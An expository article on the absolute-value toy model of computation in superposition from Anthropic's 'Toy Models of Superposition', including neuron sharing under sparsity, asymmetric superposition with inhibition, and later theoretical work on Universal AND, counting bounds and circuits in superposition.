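# The absolute-value toy model of computation in superposition

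## The task: from storing features to computing with them

The absolute-value toy model is a small neural network that researchers at the AI company Anthropic used to study how a network can compute with more variables than it seems to have neurons for. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained the network to output the absolute value of each number in a list, with most of the numbers zero in any one example. A dedicated circuit for one absolute value takes two neurons, but they found that a network with far fewer than two neurons per input could still do the job approximately when nonzero inputs were rare enough. In the networks that training produced under those conditions, each neuron served several inputs at once.

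The question comes from interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a trained network do. This would be fairly easy if every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as a left-facing curve or a dog's snout in an image classifier. Some neurons in real networks do, and these are called monosemantic. Many others, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network represents more things than it has neurons, so some neurons have to respond to more than one. This is hard to check in a real network because nobody has a list of what the network represents. It is easier to check in a toy model because the experimenter chooses what the network has to represent.

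### Storing five features in two dimensions

A feature is a single property or variable that a network represents. In the toy models, each feature is one coordinate xᵢ of an input with n coordinates. The features are sparse, meaning each is nonzero with only a small probability p (the 2022 paper uses S = 1 − p, the probability of a zero). This imitates real data, where most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

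The paper's first model only stores features. It squeezes n of them into a hidden vector h with m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column Wᵢ for each feature, which is the feature's direction in the m-dimensional hidden space. The hidden vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, and the network uses this as its estimate of each feature. The bias b adds a constant to each estimate. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Nonzero features in this model take values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a negative estimate is always wrong, and setting it to zero brings it closer to the true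 value.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, in which each feature carries a weight Iᵢ, its importance:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over the training inputs.

The smallest instructive case has five features, two hidden dimensions and fifteen adjustable numbers. When every feature was active on every input, the trained network represented the two most important features as perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs of opposite arrows and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In the two sparser cases, the network represented more features than it had dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

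Superposition causes interference, the error that one feature causes in the output of another. Suppose a network represents five features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon of arrows of length 1, with no bias, and only the first feature is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, the five estimates are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The first is right and the other four should be zero. The squares of those four add up to 1.5, so if the five features matter equally and are active one at a time, the total error over the five cases is 7.5. Giving two features their own dimensions and leaving out the other three gives a total error of only 3, so the pentagon is the worse choice without the ReLU. The ReLU sets both −0.81s to zero, which reduces the pentagon's total error to about 0.95. A bias of −0.31 removes the remaining interference as well. It also shrinks the correct output from 1 to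 0.69, but the total error still falls, to about 0.48.

Elhage and colleagues describe this as a balance between feature benefit, the error saved by representing a feature at all, and interference. For inputs with a single active feature at value 1, the interference part of the loss is

Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

In the corresponding linear model, this term is Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², which penalises positive and negative dot products alike. With the ReLU, there is no penalty when the dot product is negative, meaning that the two vectors point away from each other.

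All of this holds only while one feature is active at a time, so it depends on sparsity. If each of five features is nonzero 5% of the time, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only about 2% have more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works out the simplest case exactly. Two independent yes/no features, each on with probability p, share one dimension with arrows +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are correct unless both features are on, when the features cancel and both outputs are zero. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature exactly and always outputting zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 its error is one tenth as large.

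Researchers have kept working on this storage model. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version where all features are equally important, to find when training drops some of them and when it stores them all.

### Why storage does not show computation

The storage model shows that sparse features can survive compression, but its target is its own input, and copying an input is a linear task. Zephaniah Roe and Rick Goldstein point out in *alternative models of superposition* that the five-feature network uses its ReLU to clean up interference and doesn't learn any nonlinear rule. Later layers of a real network have to do something with the features they receive, such as detect that two of them are present together. Even if two yes/no features can both be read off a hidden vector, there may be no neuron that has computed their logical AND. In *Compressed Computation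 under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) consider representation in superposition fairly well understood by now, but not computation in superposition.

Elhage and colleagues reached computation in two steps. Their intermediate model puts a ReLU on the hidden layer too, and keeps the old task of reproducing the input:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

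The extra ReLU is there to make individual neurons meaningful. In the storage model, the hidden axes are arbitrary. Rotating every arrow by the same rotation O changes W to OW but leaves the output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. A feature that lies along the first axis in one version of the network can lie along a diagonal in another version that behaves identically, so it makes little sense to ask what the first hidden coordinate means. A hidden ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating before the ReLU generally gives a different function. The paper calls such a set of special axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons, but it creates some pressure for them to do so, so it makes sense to check whether they do.

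Later experiments in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) support this. In every network tested, the activations came to cluster around the directions along which the activation function acts. Applying the function along directions other than the standard coordinate axes made the activations cluster around those directions instead, so the activation function seems to determine where the clusters form.

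With ten features and five neurons, the intermediate model behaved much as one would hope. These small networks were hard to optimise, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 for each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron served one feature. As the features became rarer, neurons began to share, and at p of 0.04 or below each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. (Five neurons form exactly ten pairs.)

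The task does not need the hidden ReLU, which only interferes with copying, so training bypasses it where possible. If the hidden neurons have adjustable biases, a neuron whose weighted input ranges from −1 to 1 can acquire a bias of 1. Its ReLU then receives only numbers from 0 to 2, which it passes through unchanged. This makes the neuron linear apart from a constant, which the output bias can subtract. Elhage and colleagues found that the trained networks did this, setting all the hidden biases positive. Removing the biases did not solve the problem. Given enough features, the network simulated a bias by averaging over many of them, since a sum of many small positive contributions is roughly constant. The ten-feature runs used so few features partly to avoid this. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, repeated the experiments with this model and reported identical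 findings in a comment published with the paper.

So the intermediate model gives some information about which neurons carry which features, but the features still share neurons only for storage. The paper considers this a significant weakness of the model.

### The absolute-value network

The remedy was to change the target so that the network has to output |xᵢ| for each input xᵢ. A hidden layer that behaves linearly cannot compute this. If every hidden neuron stays in its linear range, each output neuron receives a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. The ReLU at the output can set part of that function to zero, but the result still only rises or only falls as xᵢ increases. The absolute value falls until xᵢ reaches zero and rises afterwards, so the hidden neurons have to provide the nonlinearity.

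The data change in one respect. Each input is still zero with probability 1 − p, but a nonzero input is now uniform on [−1, 1]. Without negative values the task would collapse into the old one, since |x| = x for every x that is not negative. The network is

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

where W₁ carries the n inputs to the m neurons and W₂ carries the m neurons to the n outputs. The hidden layer has no bias. The loss is the same importance-weighted squared error as before, with |xᵢ| as the target:

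L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (|xᵢ| − y′ᵢ)², summed over the training inputs.

W₁ and W₂ are now separate matrices that training adjusts independently, whereas the earlier models used one matrix and its transpose. The reason becomes clear from the standard way to build an absolute value out of ReLUs:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One neuron takes the input x with weight +1 and is on only when x is positive, while a second takes it with weight −1 and is on only when x is negative. The output adds the two, each with weight +1. For x = 0.6, the first neuron gives 0.6 and the second gives ReLU(−0.6) = 0, so the sum is 0.6. For x = −0.6, the first gives 0 and the second gives ReLU(0.6) = 0.6, so the sum is also 0.6. If the output reused the input weights of +1 and −1, it would compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is just x.

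Elhage and colleagues picture a much larger network without superposition, in which every feature has its own neuron. The input x and the output y′ represent two successive layers of that imagined network, so each of their coordinates is a single feature. The hidden layer h represents the smaller, real network. In practice, researchers can observe only something like h, and the clean features before and after it are a hypothesis. The toy model includes all three layers, so researchers can check whether a few shared neurons reproduce the computation of many dedicated ones. Elhage and colleagues also suggest that real networks in general may be noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones. The toy model makes it possible to test that idea in one case, but doesn't show that it holds for language models.

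Before making neurons scarce, "Toy Models of Superposition" reports a control with 3 features and 6 neurons, exactly two neurons per feature. Training found the textbook circuit, in which each feature has one neuron for its positive side and one for its negative side, and the output adds the two. No neuron served two features, so there was no interference. This shows that gradient descent, the training procedure, can find the exact solution when there is room for it, so sharing in a more crowded network cannot simply be put down to a failure to discover the circuit.

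The circuit can be read off the trained weights, but the raw size of an input weight is not meaningful by itself. Because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive number α, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by α and dividing all the weights out of it by α leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a neuron with input weight 2 and output weight ½ turns 0.6 into 1.2 and then back into 0.6, so it has the same effect as a neuron with both weights equal to 1. The meaningful quantities are the relative sizes of the weights into one neuron and the product of an input weight and an output weight along a path. To make their pictures comparable, Elhage and colleagues rescaled every neuron so that its largest input weight had magnitude 1. After rescaling, a dedicated neuron appears as a single weight of +1 or −1, and a shared neuron as several weights of different sizes.

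This freedom is much narrower than the one in the storage model. Rescaling stretches a neuron's axis but never mixes it with another, so it doesn't change which features each neuron is used for.

Because the circuit uses two neurons for each absolute value, a network with m neurons can compute m/2 absolute values exactly without sharing neurons between features. To compute more, it has to use some neurons for more than one feature. This is computation in superposition in the broad sense, which means computing nonlinear functions of sparse features with shared neurons. Later researchers mostly use the term more strictly, for a layer that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which here means more than m absolute values. A network with 6 neurons that computed the absolute values of 4 features would meet the broad definition but not the strict one.

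## How the trained network shares neurons, and what this shows

Elhage and colleagues gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons to see how it would learn to use too few neurons. A dedicated circuit for one absolute value uses two neurons, so a network built from such circuits could handle only 20 features and would have to ignore the other 80. The features' importance followed the curve Iᵢ = 0.8ⁱ, so each feature mattered 80% as much as the one before it. They chose these sizes partly for convenience, because the network learns the task more easily with more neurons, but a much larger one would be hard to draw.

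*Toy Models of Superposition* trains the network at seven levels of sparsity. For each level, it shows every neuron as a stack of its input weights, with one block per feature. How polysemantic each neuron is was judged by eye from these stacks.

### Sharing grows as features become rarer

| p | Average number of active features | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | Each serves a single feature |
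| 0.3 | 30 | Each still serves a single feature |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | A small number are highly polysemantic and carry features of low importance |
| 0.01 | 1 | More of them are polysemantic |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | The polysemantic neurons become even more so |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | All are highly polysemantic |

The middle column, which is 100 times p, is not in the paper but helps explain the pattern. A network can arrange its weights so that one active feature does little damage to the outputs of the others, but this gets much harder when several features are active at once. At p = 0.1, nearly every input has several active features, and there is little sharing. At p = 0.001, about 90% of inputs have no active features and only about 0.5% have two or more, so features that share neurons are rarely active together.

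Sharing also starts with the least important features. At p = 0.01, some neurons are highly polysemantic, but many still serve a single feature, which tends to be one of the most important. Examining this network one neuron at a time would give a fairly accurate account of the important features and a confusing one of the rest. The storage model showed a similar division, in which the important features kept their own directions. Here the division also appears among the neurons, although the loss assigns importance only to features.

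The task requires the hidden ReLUs, so the shared neurons must do some of the computation as well as carry values to the output. Elhage and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds solutions that usefully approximate the computation even when each neuron encodes a mix of features. This is their main evidence for computation in superposition.

### Primary and secondary features

Many of the shared neurons have one large weight, for what Elhage and colleagues call the neuron's primary feature, and one or more small weights for secondary features.

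Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its primary feature and 0.2 on each of four others, and only one feature is active at a time. The primary feature can raise the neuron's activation to 1, but the others can raise it only to 0.2, so every activation above 0.2 comes from the primary feature. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly would think it was monosemantic and miss the other four features, which appear only at weaker activations.

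Researchers had already seen something like this in language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but also respond to other meanings, often more weakly. Earlier work on vision models had found layers in which most neurons represented one feature and some represented additional features on a different scale. Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance to the toy model suggestive.

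*Toy Models of Superposition* also points to two observations that fit the link between rarity and sharing. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the fraction of polysemantic neurons increases with depth, as expected if later layers detect more specific and therefore rarer features, such as floppy ears rather than edges. In transformer language models, the first layer of neurons is often extremely polysemantic. This would make sense if the layer has to handle very sparse features, such as those that distinguish the English word "die" from the German one.

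I expect a good toy model to fit these observations, but they are not strong evidence that real neurons are polysemantic for the same reason.

Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions also makes neurons polysemantic, without superposition, and that polysemantic neurons appear even in networks with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. A neuron's strongest activations can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found coherent patterns in the inputs that most activate a random direction about as often as in those that most activate a trained neuron.

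### Asymmetric superposition and inhibition

Elhage and colleagues traced the weights of one trained network to find out how it shares neurons. The network had limited superposition, and many of its weights formed ordinary absolute-value circuits. The main exceptions were two pairs of neurons with the same pattern, which the researchers call asymmetric superposition and inhibition.

It helps to treat the positive and negative sides of each feature separately, since a dedicated circuit gives each side its own neuron. A shared neuron can handle the positive side of x₁ and the negative side of x₂. The symmetric way to do this uses input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1:

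h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with h added to both y₁ and y₂.

If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then h = 1. The neuron correctly adds 1 to y₁, but it also adds 1 to y₂, which should be zero. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, then h is again 1, and the neuron correctly adds 1 to y₂ but also adds 1 to y₁, which should be zero. In both cases, the interference is as large as the correct output.

The asymmetric version, again with the paper's example weights, is

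h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), with ½h added to y₁ and 2h added to y₂.

The paper does not work through the numbers, but they follow directly. With x₁ = 1 alone, h = 2, so the neuron adds the correct 1 to y₁ and a spurious 4 to y₂. With x₂ = −1 alone, h = ½, so it adds the correct 1 to y₂ and a spurious 0.25 to y₁. The first feature now interferes with the second four times as much as before, while the second barely interferes with the first.

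A single neuron cannot avoid this trade-off. If its input weights are a and −c, its output weights must be 1/a and 1/c to get both features right. Then x₁ = 1 adds a/c to y₂, and x₂ = −1 adds c/a to y₁. The product of the two errors is always 1, so reducing one increases the other. On its own, the asymmetric neuron is much worse than the symmetric one, with squared errors that add up to about 16 rather than 2.

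The second neuron in the pair deals with the large error by inhibiting y₂ when x₁ is positive. For example, suppose it computes ReLU(x₁) and feeds into y₂ with weight −4. When x₁ alone is positive, y₂ receives 4x₁ from the first neuron and −4x₁ from the second, which cancel. When x₂ alone is negative, the second neuron is off and y₂ is still correct. The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. With a weight of −5, the total would be −x₁, which the output ReLU would turn into zero. Elhage and colleagues describe this as converting positive interference, which could greatly increase the loss, into negative interference, which does little harm.

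With the inhibition in place, y₂ can only be wrong when both features are active, which happens on 0.05², or 0.25%, of inputs at p = 0.05. Even then, assuming the positive side of x₂ has its own neuron, y₂ is wrong only if the two features have the same sign. With x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, for example, the first neuron contributes 1.5 to y₂, the inhibition contributes −2 and the dedicated neuron contributes 0.5, so the total is 0 when it should be 0.5. Errors in y₁ are more common, because they occur whenever x₂ alone is negative, but never larger than 0.25.

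This may also explain some of the neurons with primary and secondary features. After the rescaling that Elhage and colleagues used for their pictures, the asymmetric neuron has input weights of 1 and −¼, so it would appear to have one large weight and one small one.

The paper's written explanation covers only the inhibition, so it does not show how sharing saves neurons. Two dedicated neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂), would do the same work as the pair with no error. If the second neuron only inhibits, the network gains nothing by sharing the first.

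One way to get a saving is to have the inhibiting neuron also carry one side of a third feature. The following weights are an illustration and do not come from the paper:

h₂ = ReLU(½x₁ − 2x₃), with ½h₂ added to y₃ and −8h₂ added to y₂.

- With x₁ = 1 alone, h₂ = ½. It subtracts 4 from y₂, which cancels the interference from the first neuron, and adds a small error of 0.25 to y₃.
- With x₃ = −1 alone, h₂ = 2. It adds the correct 1 to y₃ and subtracts 16 from y₂, which the output ReLU turns into zero.

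Two neurons now handle three sides. With one feature active at a time, the only errors are in y₁ and y₃, each at most 0.25. Giving two of the sides their own neurons and dropping the third would produce errors of up to 1. If the features are equally important, dropping a side produces eight times as much total squared error on average as sharing does. But a negative x₃ usually reduces y₂ to zero when x₂ is also active, so sharing works only if the features are rarely active together. The trained network may save neurons in some other way.

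Elhage and colleagues say a few other weights remain unexplained, but believe they act as small conditional biases. They do not report removing an inhibiting neuron to test whether the error in y₂ rises, as their account predicts. Shi and colleagues likewise regard the mechanism as established only in the toy setting inspected in the paper.

### Limits of the experiment

The sweep shows that neuron sharing increases with sparsity, but not how much extra computation the sharing allows. This can't be worked out from the loss because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, changing the sparsity changes the task, so losses at different sparsities are not comparable. For example, a network that always outputs zero has an expected squared error of p/3 on each feature, so its loss falls a hundredfold between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001 even though it computes nothing.

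A fairer test would hold the sparsity fixed and compare the trained network with one that gives dedicated circuits to the 20 most important features and ignores the rest. The section on the absolute-value network reports no such comparison. Researchers later made one for a similar toy model, but a follow-up study disputed that the trained network's advantage came from computation in superposition. The comparison is especially relevant here because the first 20 features carry about 98.8% of the total importance, a figure that follows from the importance curve, though the paper does not give it. A network with 20 perfect circuits would therefore remove almost all of the weighted error, since the other 80 features account for only the remaining 1.2% of the importance.

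The paper says that the network represents more features than it has neurons, but doesn't report the error on each feature. It is therefore hard to tell whether the network computes more than 40 absolute values well, as the strict definition of computation in superposition requires.

The setting is also easier than a real network's. Only the hidden layer is compressed. Each input and each output has its own coordinate, whereas a layer in the middle of a language model probably has to read features that already overlap and write its results back in the same form. The output layer also has a separate ReLU for each of the 100 features, so the network has 140 ReLUs in all. The inhibition mechanism depends on the output ReLUs to remove negative interference. If a later layer read y₂ through a linear map instead, the −16 in the example above would be a large error.

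Each target also depends on just one feature, so the task doesn't test whether shared neurons can compute interactions between features, such as detecting that two are both present. The features are independent of one another, which is unlikely to hold in real data.

Several outside researchers reported replications in comments published with the paper, but the experiments they named were from other sections.

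Elhage and colleagues' intuition was that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would probably carry over to real networks, but they were much less certain about the geometry and the learning dynamics. They also drew a tentative implication for neuroscience. Some neuroscientists have proposed that brain areas compress their signals to send them over long distances but compute locally with sparse, uncompressed ones. The absolute-value network shows that useful computation is possible under "a moderate degree of superposition", so the local signals might be somewhat compressed too.

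"Toy Models of Superposition" leaves open whether the absolute value is representative of computation in general or a special case, which kinds of function a network can compute in superposition, and whether those functions need a sparse structure.

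## How many functions a layer can compute: the theory that followed

In 2024, several researchers began to work out mathematically how many functions a layer can compute with shared neurons, a question they thought earlier work had left mostly open. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues write in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that earlier models either involve "almost no computation", for which they cite "Toy Models of Superposition", or do part of the computation outside superposition. In a 2024 post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel write that Anthropic's model shows how to compress sparse variables and read them out again, but not how to compute with them in compressed form.

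The first description fits the storage model but is too strong for the absolute-value network, whose task is nonlinear. The second criticism applies to the absolute-value network, because each of its inputs has its own coordinate. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) say that Anthropic's papers, including "Toy Models of Superposition", influenced their general approach and inspired their definition of sparsity.

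The theory changed the problem in several ways. Each feature was 1 when present and 0 when absent, and at most s features were present on any input. All features were equally important, unlike in the absolute-value experiment. Each output combined two or more features, and the inputs could already be compressed.

### A stricter readout

How many functions a layer has computed depends on the readout, the map from neuron activations to a function's value. Hänni and colleagues require a linear readout that is accurate on every permitted input. For each function f, there must be a fixed vector r, which may include a constant term, such that

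|r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε for every permitted input x,

where a(x) is the vector of neuron activations and ε is a small tolerance. They contrast this with the readout in "Toy Models of Superposition", which applies a ReLU to each output and only has to be accurate on average:

E‖F(x) − ReLU(R a(x))‖ < ε,

where F(x) lists all the features and R is the readout matrix.

The inhibition mechanism uses output ReLUs to remove negative interference, which the linear standard does not allow. The linear standard also rules out large errors on rare inputs, which a limit on average error would allow.

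Nonlinear output units can even do the whole computation. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store n yes/no features as random directions in one vector and compute the AND of each pair with a separate threshold unit. The unit adds the vector's components along the two features' directions and fires if the total is above a cutoff such as 1.5. When log s is much smaller than log n, the vector needs only about 2 to 16 times s log n dimensions, depending on the cutoff and how strictly one counts errors. But this method needs one unit per AND, so it saves no neurons.

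A linear readout of the inputs cannot do this if ε is below ¼. The best linear estimate of "x₁ AND x₂" is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼, which is wrong by ¼ in all four cases, so the neurons have to provide the nonlinearity.

Hänni and colleagues also reject a weaker standard, under which the readout only has to score every input that has the feature above every input that lacks it. The gap between the two groups can then be so small that slight noise closes it. They make a stronger claim too, that a ReLU layer may be unable to separate the AND of two such features even in this weak sense. Their example uses two features that record whether x₁ and x₂ are positive. I don't think the example works, because

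ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both are. The problem of small gaps remains.

### Universal AND

Universal AND is the task of computing the AND of every pair of n yes/no inputs. Three of the four researchers behind the Hänni paper had posed it in an earlier post. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. The shared solution works as follows:

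1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. Each possible connection exists with probability q and has weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron that sees c active inputs then outputs ReLU(c − 1), so it stays off unless it sees at least two.
3. To read "i AND j", average the outputs of all the neurons that see both i and j.

Suppose ten neurons receive both input 1 and input 2, and one of them also receives input 7. If only inputs 1 and 2 are active, all ten neurons output 1, so their average, which is the readout for "1 AND 2", is correct. If only inputs 1 and 7 are active, nine neurons receive only one active input, so they output 0. The tenth receives two and outputs 1, so the readout is 0.1 instead of 0. If all three inputs are active, the readout is 1.1 instead of 1.

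Interference in this construction can only raise the readout, so an output ReLU would not remove it, and the construction itself has to keep it small. When input 1 is active, the disturbance from input 7 equals the fraction of the pair's neurons that are also connected to input 7, which is about q. A smaller q therefore reduces interference, but it also leaves fewer neurons for each pair, since only about mq² of the m neurons are connected to both members.

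Hänni and colleagues set q to log² n/√m, which gives each pair about log⁴ n neurons. For a fixed s, the interference then shrinks roughly as 1/√m when one member of the pair is active. It shrinks faster when neither member is active, because a neuron connected to both members then interferes only if it is also connected to two other active inputs. They conclude that a width of about log⁸ n/ε² is enough. This width is polylogarithmic in n, meaning it grows as a power of log n, while the number of ANDs grows as n².

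However, log₂⁸ n can be very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that it is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair of inputs.

The formula describes growth for very large n, so it gives a poor estimate of the width at any particular size. A standard bound on random counts, which does not come from the paper, gives a much better one. If at most three of the million inputs are active and each neuron is connected to about one input in 60, then 27 million neurons will almost certainly keep every error below 0.1. That is about 18,000 times fewer than the number of ANDs, but still more than the number of inputs.

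The method also computes ANDs of more than two inputs, using a bias of −(r − 1) for r inputs. Any yes/no function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs, the inputs themselves and a constant. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂).

### Random networks

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with normally distributed random weights and no biases also makes every AND readable, with about 1/ε² neurons up to log factors. The readout for a pair of inputs adds the activations of the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the others.

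If only one of the two inputs is active, the other's weight doesn't affect any neuron, so the two groups cancel on average. If both are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. With standard normal weights and no other active inputs, the average activation is about 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the opposite-sign group, and the readout measures this difference.

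This matters for interpretability because researchers often test what a network represents by fitting a linear readout, called a probe, to its activations. Hänni and colleagues point out that a successful probe for an AND may only have found something that random weights would also produce, so it is weak evidence that the network uses that AND. Their proofs also do not show which circuits a network learns in training. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on Universal AND learned dense circuits.

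### Compressed inputs and depth

If n features arrive compressed into m dimensions, the layer has to work from estimates of them, and these estimates contain interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit on how much. Suppose a linear readout is scaled so that each feature contributes exactly 1 to its own estimate. The typical (root mean square) contribution of one feature to another's estimate is then at least

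√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))),

or about 1/√m when n is much larger than m. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is 0.095.

Hänni and colleagues combine the estimation and the random connections in a single weight matrix. Their theorem gives a width of about √n/ε² for this case, up to log factors, while their abstract gives n^(2/3). The two widths are both upper limits on what is needed, so they do not contradict each other, but the main text does not explain the difference.

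A rough calculation may explain the larger figure. A neuron connected to a fraction q of the features adds up nq estimates, each with a random error of about 1/√m, so its total error is about √(nq/m). Since q is about 1/√m, the error stays small only if m is larger than about n^(2/3). A width of √n therefore seems to need a different construction. The random network is a candidate, since Hänni and colleagues extend the result for that network to compressed inputs and say that n can then be any fixed power of m.

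Errors become more serious when the outputs feed another layer, because each new neuron adds up many slightly wrong values. Over many layers, the error can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put a correction layer between successive AND layers. This layer can remove small errors because the correct values are always 0 or 1. For example, the function 2ReLU(z − ¼) − 2ReLU(z − ¾) turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1.

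With these corrections, they state that a network of width about n^(2/3)s², up to log factors, can imitate a circuit with n gates in each layer. The circuit's depth can be any polynomial in n, and the network needs two layers for each circuit layer. The result covers all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

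This kind of correction would not work for absolute values. A value of 0.45 could be correct or could be 0.5 with an error, and rounding cannot distinguish the two cases. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to yes/no features as the first limitation of their theory.

### The counting argument

Adler and Shavit asked how narrow a network can be if its architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of K ANDs, with the weights determining which list it computes. Different lists need different weights, so there must be at least as many weight settings as there are lists.

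Even a single set of K pairs has K! possible orders. Specifying one takes log₂ K! bits, or roughly K log K. For 1,000 ANDs, this is about 8,500 bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, m neurons in each layer and a fixed number of bits per weight can hold at most a constant times m² bits. The width must therefore be at least about √(K log K).

The bound also holds for networks that make mistakes, as long as they are right on more than half of a particular set of K test inputs, each of which makes exactly one of the ANDs true. Adler and Shavit could not use all inputs with two active features, because most of these make every AND in a short list false, so a network that always output zero would be right nearly all the time. They choose a large collection of orders that differ from one another on so many test inputs that even a faulty network's outputs are enough to identify which order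 it was meant to compute.

They also construct a network that comes close to this limit. It has O(√K log K) neurons and a fixed number of layers, and it computes any K ANDs without error when at most two inputs are active. (One version of the abstract puts the logarithm inside the square root, which would match the lower bound exactly, but the body of the paper gives the larger figure.) Allowing s active inputs multiplies the width by about s2ˢ log n. For s = 10, s2ˢ alone is 10,240.

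Universal AND gives each input a random set of neurons and relies on the overlaps between sets. Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own random set and route the output's two inputs to that set. This works well when each input feeds few outputs. An input that feeds many would activate too many sets at once, so for pairs of such inputs they use a method closer to Universal AND. They use a third method for pairs with one input of each kind. Thresholds then remove the remaining noise, so errors don't build up when the outputs feed another network of the same kind.

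Storing the results requires a much narrower layer than computing them. If only a few of the K results are active at once, about log K dimensions are enough, because K nearly perpendicular directions fit in that many dimensions. A layer with m neurons can therefore store a number of features that is exponential in m, but an architecture of width m can compute at most about m²/log m ANDs.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that can compute every list in a family, and it sets no limit on any one list. It is therefore consistent with Universal AND, which is a single fixed task. For Universal AND, K is about n²/2, so √(K log K) is larger than n, yet Hänni and colleagues need far fewer than n neurons when n is large enough. If order does not matter, there is only one way to choose all the pairs, although there are many ways to choose some of them, so the weights do not have to specify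 a choice.

The two results also differ in what they count. In Universal AND, the width m includes only the neurons, not the vectors that read out the individual ANDs. Shi and colleagues add that rounding makes a readout exact if its error is below ½, so the difference is not simply between approximate and exact answers.

The absolute-value task is also a single fixed function, so the counting argument sets no limit on how many absolute values a given number of neurons can compute.

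### From logic gates to small networks

Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea from single gates to whole networks. They wanted to fit T small networks, each d neurons wide, into one large network m neurons wide, with at most s of the small networks active at a time. Several neurons in the large network represent each neuron in a small network, and averaging over them recovers that neuron's value, much as in Universal AND. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit grows with the number of parameters in the large network, rather than with the number of neurons.

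A note later added to the original paper says that some of its mathematics was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) explains that the errors in the original construction grow too much over several layers, and gives a repaired version. Much of the error arises because active small networks disturb inactive ones that share neurons with them. In the next layer, these disturbances return to the active networks as noise.

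The repair limits how much any two small networks overlap. It also requires that small disturbances not affect an inactive network, which stops most of the noise from spreading. The typical error is then about √(sTd²/m²). For errors to stay small on every input, T can be at most about m²/(s²d²), up to log factors, so the original conclusion about parameters still holds.

The benefit of sharing depends heavily on size. With d = 4, s = 2 and a typical error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first formula allows about 310 small networks at m = 1,000, compared with 250 without sharing. At m = 10,000, it allows about 31,000, compared with 2,500.

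This framework requires circuits that are robust to small disturbances, so as it stands it does not cover the 2022 task. An absolute-value circuit is a small network with two neurons, but it lacks this robustness. If its input should be 0 but is 0.05, its output is also 0.05. Linsefors and Bushnaq say that slight changes to a circuit can make it robust enough, but they leave the details to later work.

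They also consider the absolute-value experiment insufficient to demonstrate computation in superposition, a term they reserve for computation across several layers. The noise that returns from inactive networks first appears in the second layer, so a network with one computing layer and clean inputs never has to learn to suppress it. They suggest that researchers who want to keep their toy models to one layer add noise to the inputs to imitate what a later layer would receive.

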